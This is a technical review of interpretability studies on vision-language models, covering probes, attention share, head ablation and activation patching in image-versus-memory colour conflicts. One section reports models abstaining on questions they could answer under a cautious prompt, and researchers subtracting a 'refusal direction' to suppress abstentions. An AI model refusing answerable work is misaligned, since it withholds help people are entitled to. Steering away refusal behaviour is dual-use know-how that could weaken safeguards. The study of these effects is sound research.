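The paper goes on to propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model relies on textual bias and answers from the wording alone. In the other, it builds a false image internally and answers as if it had seen it. Part of the evidence is that VQA-RAD, where the probes work best, has questions that give little away. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-like examples there needed the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The researchers also measured how much the question raises the model's probability of the correct answer a\*, compared with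 an empty prompt:

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid \text{question}) - \log p(a^* \mid \text{empty prompt})$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. So the wording of the radiology questions doesn't help the model, but the model still produces mirages when answering them.

That fits the proposal but falls far short of showing that an imagined X-ray exists inside the model, since nobody decoded one. If two mechanisms were blurring the signal on the other benchmarks, separating the questions that need an image from those that don't should have sharpened it, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. The researchers reply that a model may not need the image for the same questions as a human. They call the split between two mechanisms a hypothesis and say that testing it would take interventions such as ablation. The abstract is worded much more confidently, including in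 the version listed for the ICML 2026 conference.

A model could produce either kind of mirage, answering from the question's wording or hallucinating a lesion, without any component that suppresses the real visual tokens.

### Models that decline to answer

A model that refuses to answer also leaves out what the image shows. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three models to be cautious and to abstain if the image didn't contain enough information. With this instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B declined 32% of the questions from VQA-v2, a set of open questions about photographs, and 56% of those from POPE, which asks whether a given object is present. It had answered all of them under an ordinary prompt. LLaVA-1.6 barely changed on two of the three benchmarks.

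To see whether the image still mattered inside the abstaining models, Gupta and Chakraborty blurred it heavily and measured the change in the score of the first word the model had generated. For layer l,

$$V_l = z_l^{\text{clean}} - z_l^{\text{blurred}}$$

where z is that word's score. V stayed measurable in abstaining models, from which they conclude that the models still see the answer and refuse to give it.

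The measurement doesn't support such a strong conclusion. When a model abstains, its first word is presumably "Not", "Sorry" or similar, so V measures how much the image affects the refusal. Blurring the image could well change the probability of a refusal even if the model hasn't computed an answer. The score of the correct answer would have been a more relevant measure. The paper also describes the trend inconsistently. The main text says visual influence is preserved, but appendix captions say it weakens in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA when they abstain.

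In a more informative experiment, they averaged activations separately over runs where the model abstained and runs where it answered, took the difference as a "refusal direction", and subtracted it while the model ran. On VQA-v2, Qwen's abstentions fell from 32% to 9% of questions, while correct answers rose by 18 percentage points and wrong ones by 5. If its other answers did not change, nearly four in five of the answers it gave in place of abstentions were correct, so the model could often have answered correctly without abstaining.

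The result doesn't hold on every benchmark. On POPE, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, which is about what guessing would produce on yes-or-no questions. On GQA, which asks about objects and their relations, the increases were 10 and 13 points.

Some of the refusals also look reasonable. When asked where the animals in a picture live, Qwen answered "In the zoo" under the ordinary prompt and "Not visible" under the cautious one. A push towards refusing also competes with every answer, whether that answer comes from the image or from memory. Testing whether the refusal direction also suppresses visual information would require comparing answer scores on two versions of the picture.

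### Why readable information may go unused

There is a simple mathematical reason why a probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use. Let d be the direction in the residual stream that encodes "blue", and suppose the next component multiplies the vector h by a matrix W. If Wd = 0, then

$$W(h + d) = Wh$$

and the component's output is the same whether or not the blue is there. A probe whose weights line up with d would still detect it perfectly. Researchers choose the probe's weights to find the information, whereas training chose W to predict the next word.

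*Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) tracked visual tokens through the layers and found that they keep changing substantially in the late layers, but that these changes affect the answer less and less. Reusing the layer-24 visual tokens in all later layers lowered performance only a little. A probe on the last few layers may therefore find plenty of detail that has almost no effect on the answer, because the text positions already contain the visual information needed for it.

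Testing whether a model uses the information in its internal states requires changing the activations. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) did this with pictures that people can see as either a bird or a rabbit. The researchers used the logit lens to find the visual tokens that favoured one of the two words, then ablated them. The probability of that word in the answer fell to nearly zero, so in this case the model relied on the information that the lens had found.

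Veikherman and colleagues tried the opposite, giving the encoded evidence more influence. At every layer, they multiplied the weight of attention from the question's words to the visual tokens on the object by about 7 relative to everything else. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where their probe had found the evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't. It also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

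So the probe picks out errors that the model can correct more easily. But about three quarters of them remained after attention was increased, perhaps because the attention heads can't use the evidence in the form it takes, or because memory still outweighs it. The corrected answers don't show that anything was suppressing the visual signal either, since amplifying a weak signal can be enough to outweigh a competing memory that never interfered with it.

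## Attention to visual tokens, and what happens when it is blocked

Veikherman and colleagues corrected some errors by strengthening attention to the object in question, so too little attention is a plausible reason for a model to ignore its image. Researchers often measure attention as the share of a head's attention weight that falls on the visual tokens. This share is a poor measure of how much information the head takes from the image, though it is easy to compute.

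### Why attention share is a poor measure of use

Attention share adds up a head's attention weights but leaves out the value vectors they multiply. If a head gives a background patch a weight of 0.6 and the patch's value vector has length 0.1, the patch contributes a vector of length 0.06. An object patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.2, more than three times as long.

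*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) described a real counterpart of the background patch, called a visual attention sink. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention weight but has little information relevant to the task. A head's weights must sum to one, so they are distributed among the tokens even when none of them is useful to the head. The first token of the input is often an attention sink too.

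The direction of a contribution matters as well as its size, because the direction determines which words' scores rise and which fall. The suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 attends strongly to the word whose score it lowers. A visual suppressor of the same kind would have a high attention share, so anyone using that share to measure visual grounding would count the head as evidence that the model relies on the image.

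Averaging over heads hides even more, because opposite changes in different heads partly cancel. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, took 180 objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B had correctly mentioned in captions, masked each object out of its picture, and compared the result with masking an equal area elsewhere. In one head in layer 31, the share of attention on the image fell from 0.264 to 0.206, and most of the freed weight went to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. In a head in layer 15, the share on the image did not change, but weight moved away from the first token, mainly to the word the model was writing.

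Yang and colleagues used the average share to separate hallucinated objects from real ones and got an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a predictor that used only the object's category and its place in the caption reached 0.794. A classifier that weighted each head's image attention and sink attention separately, and also used three measures of the model's confidence, reached about 0.93.

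### Blocking image keys that barely vary

Liu and colleagues, whose probes found usable visual information in attention values, also tested the effect of blocking the text's access to some of it. They used attention knockout, which adds minus infinity to chosen attention scores so that the softmax gives them zero weight. The remaining weights grow so that they still sum to 1. In the two-patch example, blocking the background patch would multiply all other weights by 2.5 and raise the object patch's contribution from 0.2 to 0.5. An improvement after a knockout can therefore come from removing the blocked tokens' contribution or from increasing the contribution of those that remain.

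LLaVA-OneVision 7B has four sets of keys in each of its 28 layers, and seven attention heads share each set. Liu and colleagues measured how much each set of image keys varied across 1,000 photographs. The variances clustered around 200 and 600, and the researchers called every set with a variance below 450 "input-agnostic". These sets dominate the early layers, become rarer in the middle, and make up 14 of the 40 sets in the last ten layers. When image keys are nearly the same for every picture, a head can't use them to find the patches that match its query.

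The researchers then stopped text tokens from attending to the image through these sets, but left the text keys in the same heads alone. In the last ten layers, this cut 98 of 280 heads off from the image. They measured the effect on POPE with the F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms:

| Input-agnostic image keys blocked | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
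| None | 78.1 | 87.9 |
| Early layers | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| Middle layers | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| Last ten layers (LLaVA) or late layers (Qwen) | 81.2 | 89.2 |

Late blocking also helped on MME, another benchmark of yes/no questions. LLaVA's average over four subsets rose from 173.3 to 179.0 out of 200, with gains on counting, colour and position. The model already had a perfect score on the fourth subset, which asks whether an object exists.

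Blocking the same number of late key sets that vary between images lowered the POPE score to 77.4, and blocking a random mixture gave 78.6. So the gain depends on which keys the researchers block. They report only one score for each control, which doesn't show how much the score varies between random choices.

Liu and colleagues think the model answers better once some of its components stop working because the values behind these keys contain artefacts, similar to the uninformative content that earlier research had found at background patches in vision encoders. On this view, the late layers read useless information from the image, which interferes with the answer. This explanation differs from suppression, which the improvement might also suggest.

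The published F1 scores can't show whether the blocked keys are suppressors, because this report defines a suppressor as a component whose removal increases the image's influence on the output, and F1 doesn't measure that influence. For example, a hypothetical model says "yes" for 70% of the objects that are present and 10% of those that are absent. With equal numbers of each, its F1 is 78. If blocking some keys makes "yes" more likely for every picture, so that the rates become 80% and 17%, F1 rises to 81, although the model may be no better at distinguishing pictures that contain the object from pictures that don't.

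A third possibility is that the blocked heads move the freed attention weight to text positions, which already hold much of the visual information by the late layers. The image might then affect the answer more, but only because the model uses an earlier copy of it. A test for suppression would compare the scores for "yes" and "no" on a photograph with the object and on the same photograph with the object erased, before and after the knockout. Until someone runs this test, harmful artefacts are at least as good an explanation as suppression.

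### Removing all visual tokens after a chosen layer

A blunter experiment, in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026), removes the visual tokens altogether partway through models from the LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL families. Each model runs as usual up to a chosen layer, after which only the text positions continue, with whatever information they have already taken from the image.

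Cutting off the visual tokens did more harm when the model had to produce more text. When it only had to choose an option letter, accuracy fell gradually as the cut moved to earlier layers. Captions of the same images deteriorated much faster, and came close to the intact model's only if the visual tokens remained available into the late layers. This makes sense because the model makes a single decision to choose a letter, but needs new details from the image throughout a caption. The scoring may also explain part of the difference, since a multiple-choice answer can be right by luck, whereas the researchers scored captions by their similarity to the intact model's captions.

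Asking the model to reason first did not make up for the missing tokens. With an early cut, both models tested on this gave more correct answers when they answered directly than when they first wrote a summary, a caption and their reasoning.

Late layers seem to need access to the visual tokens more than they need to process them further. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced late-layer visual tokens with versions from earlier layers, the meaning of the captions hardly changed. Doing the same with text tokens damaged the captions, and the damage grew with the distance between the two layers.

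Across these tests, performance improved the longer the visual tokens stayed in the model. If the late layers' use of the image did more harm than good, removing the visual tokens just before those layers should have improved performance. This is compatible with the knockout result, because Liu and colleagues blocked a selected minority of keys, while Ghosh and colleagues removed useful and harmful ones together. But it suggests that any harm from late visual tokens is limited to particular heads.

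### Removing the heads with the most visual attention

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, ranked the heads of PaliGemma-3B by their average attention to visual tokens and removed the highest-ranked ones. Another model, Gemma-3-12B, judged whether the outputs were correct:

| Heads removed | Correct captions | Correct answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 68% |
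| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Removing heads that attend to the image made captions steadily worse, but question answering improved slightly before returning to its starting level. The improvement is too small to show that some of these heads suppress visual information, although such suppression could produce one. The experiments used 100 to 200 samples, for which the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 3 to 5 percentage points.

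The paper also reports no comparison with removing random heads, so even the 17-point fall in caption accuracy could partly reflect general damage. Answers were as accurate with 20 heads removed as with none removed. Shanbhag and colleagues describe the answers after ablation as plausible guesses with little basis in the image, which may be true of individual answers.

### How researchers find visual heads

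Choosing heads by the share of their attention that goes to the whole image is crude. More recent methods use examples where the researcher knows which part of the image matters, and select heads that attend to that part.

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, used comic strips with six panels side by side. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in the first panel, the second, and so on, and recorded the attention from the last token of the prompt. A head's score is

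$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

where A<sub>k,k</sub> is the attention weight on panel k when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. The 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, became the "gaze heads". Most of them are in layers 20–28. When the model narrates a whole strip, their attention moves from panel to panel in step with the text.

To test whether these heads affect the answer, Gandikota and Bau forced their attention onto one panel while asking a general question about the strip. In 83.1% of 3,000 trials, a language model judged that the answer best matched the chosen panel, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. Doing the same to 100 random heads did not redirect the answer, and doing it to all heads produced gibberish. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) later found that gaze heads read the panel after the model has selected it, which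 is one step of a longer process. Of the 32 heads it identified for that step, 23 are among the 100 gaze heads published earlier.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, used a different task, in which the model is given a description of an object and returns the coordinates of a box around it. They scored each head by how strongly the answer tokens attended to the visual tokens inside the correct box, and called the top-scoring heads visual retrieval heads. Across eleven models, masking the top 20 lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while masking 20 random heads had little effect. With the top heads masked, the models still wrote coordinates in the right format but put the boxes in the wrong place.

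Both methods would also rate a head highly if it attends to the right object but lowers the score of the object's name. Only an intervention shows whether a head helps or harms the visual answer, but removing a single head often does very little. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in a photograph and blocked the flow of visual information through one head at a time. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score.

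They therefore blocked many heads at once, in many different combinations, and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

Here x has a 1 for every intact head and a 0 for every blocked one, and π̂ is the predicted score of the answer, scaled to be 0 with all heads blocked and 1 with none blocked. A head's coefficient θ estimates its contribution. Kim and colleagues call this method head attribution. For each of ten models, the linear model explained more than 77% of the variance in the score on average.

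In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the coefficients did not correlate significantly with the heads' attention to the image. Many early heads attended heavily to the image but contributed almost nothing. Attention was a better guide to which patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.70, although many patches with high attention weights were unimportant.

Head attribution could in principle find suppressors, because a head that lowers the score of the visual answer should get a negative coefficient. But Kim and colleagues used it to find the heads that help most, and their main sample was 200 photographs that the model had named correctly. They could easily have missed a head there that matters mainly when the model ignores the image.

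### Testing discovered heads against random ones

Gandikota and Bau tested their attention heads by redirecting attention, and Park and colleagues tested theirs by blocking it. Each paper compared its heads with one random set of heads. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) applied both tests to the same heads and compared them with many more random sets.

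They varied three choices in a discovery score. The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or described an object ("Find the truck."). They measured attention from the last prompt token, the question tokens, or the generated answer tokens. The images were either comic panels or photographs. This 2 × 3 × 2 design gives twelve scores, including the published ones, and they used each score to select its top 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B.

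Two random halves of the same data shared 96–99 of their 100 heads, so the scores are reliable. When the images changed, a median of 84 heads stayed the same. Only 55 did when the type of question changed, and 49 when attention was measured from different tokens. The top 20 heads under the two published methods had just two in common. Which heads are identified as a model's visual heads therefore depends largely on the method used to find them.

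Kadir and Sonntag then measured necessity, which is how much the model depends on a set of heads to use the image. They asked 400 multiple-choice questions about what a photograph showed and blocked the set from attending to any visual token:

$$\text{necessity} = \Delta P_{\text{matched}} - \Delta P_{\text{mismatched}}$$

Each ΔP is the drop in the probability of the correct option. In the mismatched condition, the photograph shows none of the options, so subtracting that condition's drop should remove effects unrelated to the image.

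Steerability is how far the answer follows the heads' attention when an experimenter redirects it. For this test, the model saw four photographs in a grid. The researchers forced the set's attention first onto the photograph c that matched the correct option and then onto another photograph d, and compared the probability of the correct option:

$$\text{steerability} = P(c \mid \text{attend to } c) - P(c \mid \text{attend to } d)$$

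They compared every set with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. These are the results for the heads found with photographs:

| Question and source of attention | Necessity | Steerability | Steerability, average of random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last prompt token (Gaze Heads recipe) | −0.002 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Position, question tokens | 0.036 | 0.169 | −0.056 |
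| Position, answer tokens | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Object, last prompt token | −0.002 | −0.132 | 0.257 |
| Object, question tokens | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Object, answer tokens (Park and colleagues' preferred recipe) | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.084 |

It is well established that the sets of heads found with object descriptions and question tokens are necessary. With only 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, too large to remain significant after correcting for twelve tests. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for each of the two settings that used this combination, one with comics and one with photographs. The discovered heads outscored all 250 random sets in both settings, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. Sets chosen to cause general damage, including one of 400 random heads, scored at most 0.025.

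The 100 heads with the most attention to the image overall had a necessity of −0.002, no better than random, which shows directly that attention share is a poor guide to use. Blocking even the most necessary sets of heads lowered the probability of the correct answer only from 0.995 to about 0.88, so other heads can evidently supply most of what the model needs for these easy questions. The test also measures only the net effect of 100 heads, so it could miss a few suppressors among them.

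In a further test, blocking the photograph-derived set only at the text positions between the image and the last token had as large an effect as blocking it everywhere, while blocking it only at the last token had no effect. Kim and colleagues found that visual information goes straight to the final token and the marker before it that opens the model's reply, and hardly at all to the question. The two findings may not conflict, because Kadir and Sonntag's group of positions included such formatting tokens as well as the question and the options. Kadir and Sonntag also used a different model and gave it a list of options to compare with the image.

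In the steering test, no discovered set did significantly better than its random controls. Random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could make almost any set look special or useless. A second grid test, with 100 random sets per setting, gave the same result. One failed random set is therefore weak evidence that gaze heads are unusually good at redirecting answers. This doesn't refute the 83.1% that Gandikota and Bau reported, because Kadir and Sonntag's task is quite different from describing a comic panel.

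The strength of the steering may also matter. Like Gandikota and Bau, Kadir and Sonntag used an extreme setting that in effect forces all of a head's visual attention onto one region. In a small pilot with much weaker steering, the two most necessary sets had steerability scores of 0.87 and 0.79, higher than all their random controls, which averaged −0.10 and 0.20. But there were only five random sets per setting, and a set with no special role would outscore all five about one time in six.

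## Experiments that swap or remove components when image and memory disagree

Researchers copy a component's output from one run of the model into another, or remove the component, to find out what it does when the image and the model's memory disagree. If the picture shows a blue strawberry, for example, they check whether the model then names blue or red. Redirecting a head's attention changes what information the head takes from the image, but it's a poor way to find out what the head does in these conflicts.

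### Activation patching and the restoration score

Activation patching requires two runs of a model that end in different answers. Lietzow and colleagues gave each model pictures of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue strawberry. In the visual run they asked "What color is this strawberry here?", and in the memory run "What color is a strawberry usually?". They kept only the pictures for which the model answered with the pictured color ("blue") in the visual run and the usual color ("red") in the memory run. This left 73 to 212 of the 467 pictures, depending on the model.

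They recorded the activations of both runs, then repeated one run with a single activation overwritten by its counterpart from the other. All later layers computed as usual, so the change could spread to the answer. The restoration score measures how far the answer moved:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Here Δ is the score of "red" minus the score of "blue". The patch copies an activation from the source run into the target run. A patching score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's Δ.

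Suppose the gap is +4 in the memory run and −6 in the visual run, and copying one head's activation from the visual run into the memory run moves the gap to −1. Then R = (−1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.5. The gap is negative, so the answer changes to "blue". If the two gaps had been +6 and −4, the same score would have left the gap at +1 and the answer at "red". Lietzow and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate, the share of examples in which the top answer changes.

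A restoration score can't distinguish competition from suppression. In the example, the patch might have added 5 to "blue", subtracted 5 from "red", or removed a penalty of 5 that the head had applied to "blue" in the memory run. Each of these would move the gap from +4 to −1.

### When the image's colour overtakes the remembered one

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* kept the question the same and changed the colour of the object in the image. For example, it asked "What color is the banana?" about a yellow banana and then a blue one. The study tested ten models, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 493 recoloured objects.

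Before patching anything, the researchers followed the two colours through the layers with the logit lens. For a word w and a layer ℓ, it computes

$$\text{score}_{\ell}(w) = \text{LN}(h_{\ell}) \cdot u_w$$

where h<sub>ℓ</sub> is the residual stream at the last token after layer ℓ, LN is the model's final rescaling step and u<sub>w</sub> is again the output matrix's direction for w. At the last layer this is the model's actual score. At earlier layers it is only a rough guide to which word the model favours so far, because the output matrix expects the format of the last layer.

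They took the best score among six written forms of each colour, such as "blue" and "Blue". The crossover is the first layer at which the image's colour outscores the usual colour and still does so one layer later. On average it came 36–71% of the way through the model. These are the results for the three model families tested at two sizes:

| Model | Crossover depth | Image's colour ahead at the last layer |
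|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 42% | 91% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 13B | 52% | 91% |
| InternVL2 8B | 66% | 58% |
| InternVL2 26B | 37% | 87% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 57% | 96% |

The paper presents an earlier crossover as a general effect of scale, but in LLaVA-v1.5 the crossover moved later with scale and the success rate didn't change. An early crossover isn't necessary for success. LLaVA-OneVision followed the image in 96% of cases despite crossing over at 60%, while InternVL2 8B crossed over at 66% and followed it in only 58%.

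Golovanevsky and colleagues had found a similar order when they showed models a blue strawberry and asked about the colour of "most" strawberries. The colour from memory became more probable in the middle to late layers, and the image's colour often overtook it near the end. The two colours swapped rank at least once in 58% of the colour examples in LLaVA-NeXT, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro.

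An example in which "blue" leads in the middle layers and then loses to "yellow" would be a promising place to look for a suppressor. But a late rise in the "yellow" score would also reverse the lead, so researchers would have to check which score changed and which component changed it.

The lens also has a practical problem in InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, where the colour in the image ranked between 69th and 559th among the possible next words. These models were evidently about to write something else, perhaps the start of a sentence like "The banana is blue", so the lens was comparing two words that the model wasn't going to produce at that position. This may be why InternVL2 followed the image in only 58% of examples when measured with the lens, but in 83.6% of a held-out subset when the researchers measured its accuracy for a later experiment.

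### Encoding strength and the final gap

To test whether failures start with weaker visual information, the researchers measured the distance between each model's hidden states for the blue banana and for the yellow one, three quarters of the way to the crossover. A larger distance means the model distinguishes the two pictures more strongly. The average distance in successes was 0.81 to 1.20 times the average in failures. Six of the ten models showed no significant difference, and in three of the other four the distance was larger in failures. The researchers' probes also decoded the colour equally well in successes and failures. Together, these results are good evidence against encoding loss.

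The distance also grew steadily up to the last layer. The paper concludes from this that visual encoding is never suppressed, but that doesn't follow, because the distance includes every difference between the two runs, and vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer as more layers add to them. A head could lower the score of "blue" while the total distance keeps rising.

Across the seven smaller models, success rate correlated at 0.847 with the gap between the two colours at the last layer, but at only 0.198 with encoding strength.

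However, the gap and the success rate measure nearly the same thing. The researchers counted an example as a success when the image's colour outscored the usual colour at the last layer, meaning the gap was positive, so a model with larger gaps will almost inevitably have more successes. The low correlation for encoding strength isn't very informative either, because activations have different scales in different models. The average distance ranged from 3.8 in LLaVA-NeXT to 178.6 in Janus-Pro, which doesn't mean that Janus-Pro sees colour 47 times better. Comparing successes and failures within each model avoids this difference in scale and gives much stronger evidence.

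### Swapping every position at once

The patching experiment in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* covered nine of the ten models, with 100 colour examples each. The researchers ran a model on the yellow banana, saved the hidden states at a layer near the crossover, and inserted them into a run on the blue banana. When they replaced the states at all positions, 60–84% of the answers flipped from the image's colour to the usual one. Among examples where the model had originally followed the image, the rate was 79–94%. When they replaced only the last token's state, 0–1% flipped.

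The paper treats the high flip rate as proof that the crossover layer causes the decision, but replacing all the vectors at any other layer should have the same effect. Each layer of an ordinary transformer computes only from the vectors that the previous layer produced. Once all of those vectors come from the run on the yellow banana, the rest of the computation is the same as in that run, and the model should answer "yellow". None of the 900 examples flipped from the usual colour to the image's, which is equally unsurprising because the run on the yellow banana had no blue in its input.

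Replacing just the visual tokens flipped 51–84% of the answers, while replacing just the text tokens flipped 0–2%, so at these layers the models still get the colour from the image positions. In Qwen2-VL 7B, replacing the visual tokens alone flipped 57 answers, compared with 82 for the full sequence, so some of the colour information had probably reached the text positions by then. In the three larger models, replacing the visual tokens alone produced the whole effect.

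This result is consistent with a model that reads the colour from the image after the crossover layer, and it locates the visual information well. It has little bearing on suppression, because swapping a blue image for a yellow one removes the evidence for "blue" whether or not any head suppresses it.

### Why last-token patching fails in one study and works in the other

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* concludes that last-token patching, a standard method for text-only models, does not work for vision-language models. However, Lietzow and colleagues changed many answers by patching only the last token.

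The model computes the next word's scores from the last token's final vector alone, so copying that vector from the source run at the last layer has to reproduce that run's next word. The general claim therefore can't be right. The only open question is whether copying the vector at an earlier layer also works, which depends on the layer and on what differs between the two runs.

The researchers patched layer 12 in LLaVA-v1.5, 19 in InternVL2 and 18 in Qwen2-VL, the three models for which the paper gives the layer. The average crossovers came slightly later, at layers 13.5, 21.2 and 19.8. The researchers located the crossover by applying the lens to the last token, so they patched that token just before it typically began to favour "blue". At that point it held little colour information to exchange, and later layers could still get "blue" from the image positions, which had not been patched.

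Lietzow and colleagues copied the last token's state between the visual run and the memory run, one layer at a time. Copying from the visual run into the memory run first changed half the answers 38–74% of the way through the network, depending on the model. Copying in the opposite direction did not change half the answers until 75–97% of the way through. They infer that visual grounding is the default and that answering from memory requires extra computation.

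LLaVA-NeXT, which both studies tested, illustrates why the type of contrast matters. When the two runs used the same image but different questions, patching the last token at layer 12 changed half the answers from "red" to "blue". In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, the model's average crossover was at layer 12.7, but last-token patching there did almost nothing when the runs used the same question and different images. A likely explanation is that by layer 12 the last token already reflects which question the user asked, but not yet the colour. Transferring the visual question would then make later heads retrieve "blue" from the picture, which is the same in both runs. This would also explain why patches from the visual run already work in the early layers, where the lens still finds the remembered colour ahead, because the state can carry an instruction to report the picture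 before it favours any colour word.

As a check, Lietzow and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the image. Last-token patching still worked, and the layers that mattered began 52–76% of the way through the models, in the same range as before.

The same order appears in other tasks. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether an image and a question were safe together, such as "Can I cross the light now?" with two different traffic signals. Patching the visual tokens in the edited region worked only in early layers. Patching the last token worked later, with the restoration score passing 0.5 at layer 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 18 of 28 in InternVL3-8B and 26 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. The change was abrupt. In the Qwen model, the score was 0.09 at layer 43, so testing only that layer would have suggested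 that last-token patching fails. Changing a word of the question instead of the image produced the transition at almost the same layers (45, 19 and 26).

Visual information can also pass through other words in the prompt before it reaches the final position. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, had two models read values from bar charts and swapped entries in the legend. Patching the legend's visual tokens restored the answer best in early layers, patching the name of the data series in the question worked in middle layers, and patching the final prompt position worked later. To test whether these were stages of one route, they restored the legend tokens early and then reset the series name to its altered state at a deeper layer. This reset weakened the effect of the legend patch much more than resets at control positions did.

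An experiment limited to the last token misses computation at earlier positions. For example, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* that MLP layers at the image positions of a pictured celebrity or building promote stored facts about that person or building.

### Removing the heads behind memory-based answers

After testing whole layers, Lietzow and colleagues patched individual heads at the last token in Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma models. Each head got two average restoration scores, one for each direction of copying. Most heads scored close to zero in both. The researchers drew a line through the main direction of variation and labelled the heads more than two standard deviations out as "promoting" if they moved the answer towards the source run and "suppressing" if they moved it away.

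Setting the output of all promoting heads to zero at the last token changed 68–96% of the answers in the memory run from the remembered colour to the colour in the picture. In the visual run, it changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers from the picture's colour to the remembered one. The promoting heads make up 1.6–3.8% of heads. The abstract's figure of 2.5–4.8% also includes the "suppressing" heads.

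The picture is less clear-cut for heads found by changing the image instead of the question. The table shows the share of answers that changed when the researchers removed the promoting heads found with each contrast:

| Model | Question contrast: memory answers | Question contrast: visual answers | Image contrast: memory answers | Image contrast: visual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
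| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

With the image contrast, the asymmetry reverses in three of the five models, where removal does more damage to visual answers. Lietzow and colleagues emphasise that even the highest of these visual rates, 40.6%, is well below 68%, and conclude that visual grounding is more robust. That seems fair, but visual answers were barely affected in the main experiment partly because of how the researchers chose the heads. Comparing "this" with "usually" finds heads that react to the question and misses heads that read the colour in the same way under both questions.

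The study doesn't report removing random heads as a control. This matters less because an answer counted as changed only if it became the competing colour, and general damage to the model would rarely turn "red" into "blue". Such damage could still weaken a fragile memory-based answer enough for the visible colour to replace it. These models often give the visible colour even when the question is about the usual one, so their memory-based answers may well be fragile.

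The number of heads that matter individually varies a lot between models. In PaliGemma 3B, removing a single head changed 58.7% of the memory-based answers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, no single removal changed more than 9.4%. There, 85.5% of the changes caused by removing the whole group did not occur when heads were removed one at a time. MLP layers generally had weaker effects, although removing three late ones from Qwen2.5-VL 3B changed 74% of its memory-based answers. Lietzow and colleagues think MLP layers amplify the remembered answer after attention heads have selected it.

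### Routing heads and writing heads

In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the share of attention that the labelled promoting heads placed on visual tokens was 0.19 to 0.24 higher on average when the question was about the picture. In the PaliGemma models, this share hardly changed, and the heads seem to pick up different content from the same places.

Lietzow and colleagues also converted the difference between each head's outputs in the visual and memory runs into word scores. For a few late heads, the picture's colour was among the 20 highest-scoring words in more than 80% of examples. They call these "writing heads" because the heads put the answer directly into the residual stream. For most of the other labelled heads, the colour was almost never in the top 20, even though these heads affected the answer. The researchers therefore infer that these "routing heads" control what later heads read.

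A high score for "blue" in the difference between the two outputs could mean that the head adds "blue" in the visual run or that it subtracts "blue" in the memory run. A head that subtracts it would directly suppress the visible colour. Translating the two outputs separately would distinguish these cases.

The heads labelled "suppressing" are weaker candidates for suppressing visual tokens, because they tend to oppose the source run's answer whether it comes from the image or from memory. For example, the memory run might have a gap of +4 and the visual run a gap of −6. If copying a head from the visual run moves the memory run's gap to +5, the restoration score is −0.1, and the head's activation from the run that ended in "blue" has made "red" stronger. Such heads also tend to strengthen "blue" when the researchers copy them from the memory run. GPT-2's copy-suppression head is loosely similar,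 since it lowers the score of a word that earlier layers favour.

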